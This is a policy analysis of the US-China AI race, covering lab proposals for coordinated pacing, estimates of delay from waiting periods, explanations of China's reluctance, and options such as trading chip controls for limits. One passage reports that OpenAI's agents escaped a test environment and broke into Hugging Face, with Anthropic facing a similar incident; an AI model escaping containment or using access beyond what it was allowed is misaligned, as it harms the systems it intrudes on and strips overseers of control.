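Both companies had called for coordination before the letter. In early June, Anthropic proposed a system that would let laboratories check whether their foreign rivals had slowed down. Without one, it said, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The following week, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needed time to catch up, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

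An article in Lawfare explains why AI companies have not agreed among themselves to slow down. Each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break antitrust law. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute collected tens of thousands of signatures for a six-month pause, but no laboratory paused.

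Both companies later endorsed the employees' letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". OpenAI's chief scientist gave a longer answer in *An Alien Mind*, published on the company's website on 6 September (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

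In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI continues to work towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Companies in China could make the same argument, and each company would then have a reason to hurry because the others were hurrying.

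OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development on its own after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic also paused training after a similar incident, and that both companies largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards. Both were responding to accidents, and neither had to wait for Chinese laboratories to stop too.

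Amodei opposes a pause but supports a slowdown. In September he proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry manage the pace of AI together, and that Washington seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asked for a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

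Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period itself and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh. It has also promised a policy framework on the pace of development by mid-January, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain:

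| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if it lasts | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two points |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

All these estimates are very uncertain. The voluntary steps would delay Anthropic by less than even the lowest estimates of the American lead, so the company could take them without help from Beijing. The legal waiting period could use up much of the lead, or all of it on some estimates, unless Chinese progress also slowed.

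Trent argues that pacing works as a "moat" that protects companies already in front. Those companies do have an incentive to support it, since a rule that slows everyone makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. A costly slowdown would be better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's six-week delay does not seem to have been costly. Its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the news, though investors may have had other reasons to buy.

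### Why has China not offered a slowdown?

Outside analysts explain China's position in several ways, and more than one may be right. Chinese leaders have not explained it themselves.

**China expects to catch up.** Chris McGuire worked on American AI policy towards China in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he puts America's lead at eight months and says that Beijing believes it can close the gap. China's investment in its own chips fits this view, but some Chinese engineers are less hopeful. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at best a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. Even a 20 per cent chance could be enough to keep a government in the race. In the earlier worked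 example, the Laggard did better by racing than by conceding once its chance of winning passed about 7 per cent.

**China suspects that limits would make American superiority permanent.** McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet decline. China's nuclear history is consistent with this. Beijing denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a fraud in 1963 and tested its first bomb the next year. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, two months after what it said was its last test. The United States has since accused it of testing in secret, which China denies. This pattern suggests that China accepts limits once they no longer keep it behind. But suspicion of American proposals does not explain why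 China has proposed no limits of its own, such as a common cap that would let it catch up.

**China cares more about using AI widely than about reaching the frontier.** The day before he met Trump in Shenzhen, Xi told business leaders that AI innovations had "empowered hundreds of trades and industries and reached millions of households" (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These priorities could explain why China is in less of a hurry than Washington assumes, but not why it would reject restraint, since a country that mainly wanted to use AI would lose little by limiting the largest training runs.

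China seems to see less danger in AI than the United States does, though official Chinese concern has grown. McGuire says Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while Beijing sent diplomats. He thinks Chinese leaders lack an experience like the Cuban missile crisis, which taught American and Soviet leaders how close they could come to disaster. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and that September a Chinese standards committee included loss of human control in its safety framework. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that worries about catastrophic AI risk were spreading quickly among China's scientific and policy elite, although their influence on policy was uncertain.

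The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders may worry more about American AI labs than about their own, which they believe they can manage. An uncontrolled AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. If Chinese leaders think this way, they have a selfish reason to want American companies to slow down, and they would be more likely to ask for American restraint than to offer their own.

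China may be saving any offer of restraint for a negotiation over US chip controls, which it has repeatedly asked Washington to relax. In September, however, it agreed to an incident channel without getting any chips in return. No Chinese official appears to have publicly offered to slow AI in exchange for easier access to chips, though a government might keep such an offer private until it expected the other side to respond well.

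The suspicion of American limits has the best support, because it appears in official texts and in China's behaviour over decades. The other explanations are harder to separate, since a government that expects to catch up and one that is waiting for a better price would both delay. An American proposal for mutual restraint would help to distinguish them:

| If China mainly... | It would probably answer an American proposal by... |
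|---|---|
| expects to catch up | delaying, or asking for a short agreement that it could leave |
| fears permanent inferiority | rejecting a freeze but considering a common cap |
| wants to use AI widely | accepting limits on training that left it enough chips to run models |
| sees little danger | agreeing on criminals and terrorists but not on its own laboratories |
| wants a better price | asking what would happen to chip controls |

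### What should Washington do?

American specialists disagree about whether to pressure China first, talk first or slow down first.

McGuire wants the United States to put pressure on China before seeking an agreement. He considers an effective agreement "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear American retaliation for cheating. He sees three ways to change this: let China catch up and hope it keeps its word, wait for a frightening AI accident, or widen the American lead, which he recommends. He argues that much tighter export controls could extend that lead from eight months to between 18 and 24, and that Beijing would then welcome talks that put even modest limits on American AI. Until then, he would keep any dialogue strictly about safety.

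The plan's weakness is that a two-year lead would leave Washington with less need for a deal. McGuire also says nobody could verify an agreement today, but he expects China to comply later because superior American AI would help catch it cheating. That depends on a monitoring ability nobody has yet demonstrated.

He also oversimplifies the history when he writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis. By then, the two countries had gone almost three years without nuclear tests while they negotiated, and in 1959 they had joined ten others in banning nuclear explosions in Antarctica.

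The Center for American Progress would talk first. It argues that the two governments need a shared interest in avoiding loss of control, and that they do not need to trust each other. Before the September talks it recommended that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and then ask directly whether China was open to pacing. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, a former OpenAI board member, similarly thinks that Washington could influence China by being honest about what it has observed. The centre listed five results that the talks could aim for:

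| Recommended result | Public position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A line for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed, but not known to be working |
| A definition of a genuine security threat | None announced |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue that neither side has said will discuss pacing |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None announced |
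| A joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control | Separate national accounts only |

The governments did the easiest things on the list. The proposal on research may be the most practical of the rest, because the United States could benefit from it even if China published nothing. If Chinese developers used American safety methods in open-weight models, those models would be safer for everyone who downloaded them. But safety research often overlaps with capability research. Pachocki notes that training on human feedback, an important alignment method, was also key to making early AI assistants useful.

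Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing the race. The danger is that the United States could give up much of its lead before finding out that China would not agree.

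#### Trading chips for limits

Another proposal would offer China an end to Washington's one-sided chip controls in return for joint limits. In a 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post, Otto Barten proposed a conditional treaty that would stop development only when models came close to threatening the world. A network of safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe, and the two countries would control compute on equal terms.

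This would address China's complaint about inequality, but it has a commitment problem. China could resume training overnight, while the United States could not take back chips it had already sold. The United States could reduce the risk by selling the chips in stages. If it sold a million at once, China could break the deal and keep them all. If it sold 125,000 every three months, a breach after a year would leave China with half a million. Inspectors could also require that the chips stay in declared data centres. China, in turn, would worry that the United States would stop the sales once it had gained what it wanted.

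#### Doing without a deal

In the Washington Examiner article *No to an AI armistice with China*, foreign affairs analyst Sean Durns rejects any deal. He argues that China often lies, that the Soviet Union broke several arms agreements, and that American politicians were reluctant to admit when agreements they had supported were failing. He also points out that China dismantled much of the American spy network in the country more than a decade ago, which would make cheating harder to detect. This matters most for small hidden sites and less for limits on very large training runs, because satellites can still find the largest data centres.

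Muhammad Amir, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, also doubts that a pause would work, because each state would have to give up an advantage without knowing whether its rival had done the same. He prefers rules that he thinks each state would want to follow whatever the other did, such as requiring human authorisation for lethal force and setting up crisis hotlines. Human authorisation fits that description less well than hotlines, which fit it reasonably well, because a commander whose enemy fires automatically may lose by waiting for a person to decide.

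The essay *America First* (2026) suggests that the United States might not need a deal. If Chinese laboratories make much of their progress by learning from American models, slowing the release of those models could slow China too. The essay is openly speculative and calls for someone to measure how much each Chinese model depends on American ones. Heavy dependence would make it safer for the United States to slow down first, while light dependence would make an agreement with China more important.

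### Could the November chip restrictions make a deal easier?

The new chip rules of November 2026 came with moves against smuggling, offshore chip rental and distillation. Together, these measures resemble the pressure McGuire had recommended. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the limited improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

The restrictions could make China more interested in limits by reducing its chance of winning. In the worked example, racing is worth 22.4 points to a Laggard with a 15 per cent chance of winning, while a pause that leaves it permanently in second place is worth 18, so it races. If the restrictions cut its chance to 5 per cent, racing is worth only 16.8 and it prefers the pause. Nobody knows how far the new restrictions will change China's real chances, and their effect on its interest in limits depends on what Chinese leaders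 believe those chances are.

New chip restrictions could also make China less willing to negotiate. If the Chinese government already suspects America of using safety to protect its lead, it will see the restrictions as confirmation. China will also have more reason to build its own chip industry before negotiating. Amir notes that within a year of earlier controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent. Huawei's AI chips are still about four years behind, however, so the controls have slowed China without stopping it.

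Restricting China's access to American technology could also make a slowdown harder to verify. When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia or the United States, the data centre's owner can see how much computing it uses, and Washington can ask for records. If the company moves that work to Huawei chips inside China, American officials lose this source of information. Blocking distillation could have a similar drawback, because a China that learns less from American models may fall further behind but will also be less affected if the United States later slows down.

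The US chip controls would be most useful in a negotiation if China could get them lifted by accepting limits on AI. If Chinese leaders think the controls are permanent, they have no reason to offer anything to get them lifted. Greer's refusal in September to negotiate over the controls reassures Americans who fear that Trump will trade them away for sales of farm goods to China, but it also suggests to Beijing that an offer to slow AI would not bring it more chips.
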